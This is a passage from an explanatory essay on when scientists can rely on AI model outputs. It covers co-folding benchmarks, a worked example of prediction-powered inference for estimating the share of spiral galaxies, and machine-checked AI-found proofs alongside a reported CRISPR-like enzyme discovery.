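Later work supports the same conclusion. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites a benchmark finding that the models largely memorise ligand positions. The benchmark used 2,600 complexes, all from after the models' training cutoff. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the effect is large.

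A model can still be useful for finding drugs without having learned the physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites searches for new ligands that used protein structures predicted by the earlier AlphaFold 2. These searches found about as many ligands as searches using experimental structures, and the ligands were of similar quality. This supports the reliabilist's position on predictions, especially since chemists test the candidates in a laboratory before relying on them.

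### Correcting a model's average with a few labels

When a scientist wants only an average, a statistical method can correct for a model's errors even if no one knows how the model works. Suppose astronomers want to know what share of galaxies are spirals. A model can classify 10,000 images in minutes but makes mistakes. Experts are accurate but have time for only 500.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Let f(X) be the model's answer for an image and Y the experts' answer, each 1 for a spiral and 0 otherwise. With N unlabelled images and n labelled ones, the estimate is

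θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ ( f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ )

The first sum covers the unlabelled images and gives the model's average prediction. The second covers the labelled images and gives the model's average error.

Suppose the model classifies 30 percent of the 10,000 unlabelled galaxies as spirals. Among the 500 labelled galaxies, it classifies 160 as spirals, while the experts classify 140 as spirals. The model's share is therefore too high by 20 / 500, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 − 4 = 26 percent.

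The 95 percent confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( σ²_error / n + σ²_pred / N )

where σ²_error is the variance of the model's errors on the labelled images and σ²_pred is the variance of its predictions on the unlabelled ones. Suppose the model wrongly classified 25 of the labelled galaxies as spirals and missed 5 real spirals. The error is then +1 for 25 images, −1 for 5 and 0 for the other 470, which gives a variance of 0.058. The variance of the predictions is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is

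1.96 × √( 0.058/500 + 0.21/10,000 ) ≈ 0.023

so the interval runs from 23.7 to 28.3 percent. If astronomers repeated the whole procedure many times with new galaxies, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. The interval describes the population and says nothing about any single galaxy, for which conformal prediction would be the better tool.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
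|---|---|---|
| Trust the model's 10,000 answers | 30% | 29.1–30.9% |
| Use only the 500 expert labels | 28% | 24.1–31.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 26% | 23.7–28.3% |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it ignores the model's errors and is probably wrong. The expert labels alone give a valid but much wider interval. To match the width of the corrected interval using labels alone, the experts would have to label about 1,400 galaxies instead of 500. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels required falls by about R² × 100 percent, where R² is the share of the variation in the true answers that the predictions explain. In this example R² is about 0.74, which would mean about 74 percent fewer labels, but the actual saving is around two thirds.

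A poor model can make the estimate less precise than one from the expert labels alone. If the model had wrongly classified 125 of the labelled galaxies as spirals and missed 105, the correction would still be 4 points, but the margin of error would grow to 6.0 points, against 3.9 for the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by multiplying the predictions by a weight that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative. With enough data, the result should be at least as precise as using the labels alone.

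The method makes assumptions about the data, but none about how the model works. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, the model was trained on other data, and every case has all the inputs that the model and the analysis need.

Breaking the second rule makes the intervals too narrow, because a model makes smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones. In a simulation with 200 labelled cases in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 87.1 percent of the time. Fitting the model on one part of the labelled data and correcting it on another, in rotation, raised this to 94.0 percent.

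Breaking the first rule can be worse. If the experts label only galaxies that are bright enough to classify easily, the correction may not work for faint ones. Song and colleagues show that when an example's chance of being labelled depends on the answer, every method they tried is biased, including using the labels alone.

### Results that people can check for themselves

Some outputs, most clearly mathematical proofs, require no trust in the model because other people can check them directly. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP,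 a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify. The software accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to know how the agents found the proof, or whether their written reasoning was faithful. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof by hand.

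The Navier–Stokes proof, however, is about equations, not real fluids. Fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop describing them at very small scales, well before any speed becomes infinite. Only measurements can show how well the equations describe a particular fluid.

A database search can settle only part of a biological claim. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Other researchers can look up the sequences and judge the resemblance. But the system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

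The resemblance suggests how the system might work. To check this, biologists have to make the enzymes and see whether they cut DNA or RNA, then delete the enzymes' genes from the bacteria that carry them and see whether viruses infect those bacteria more easily.
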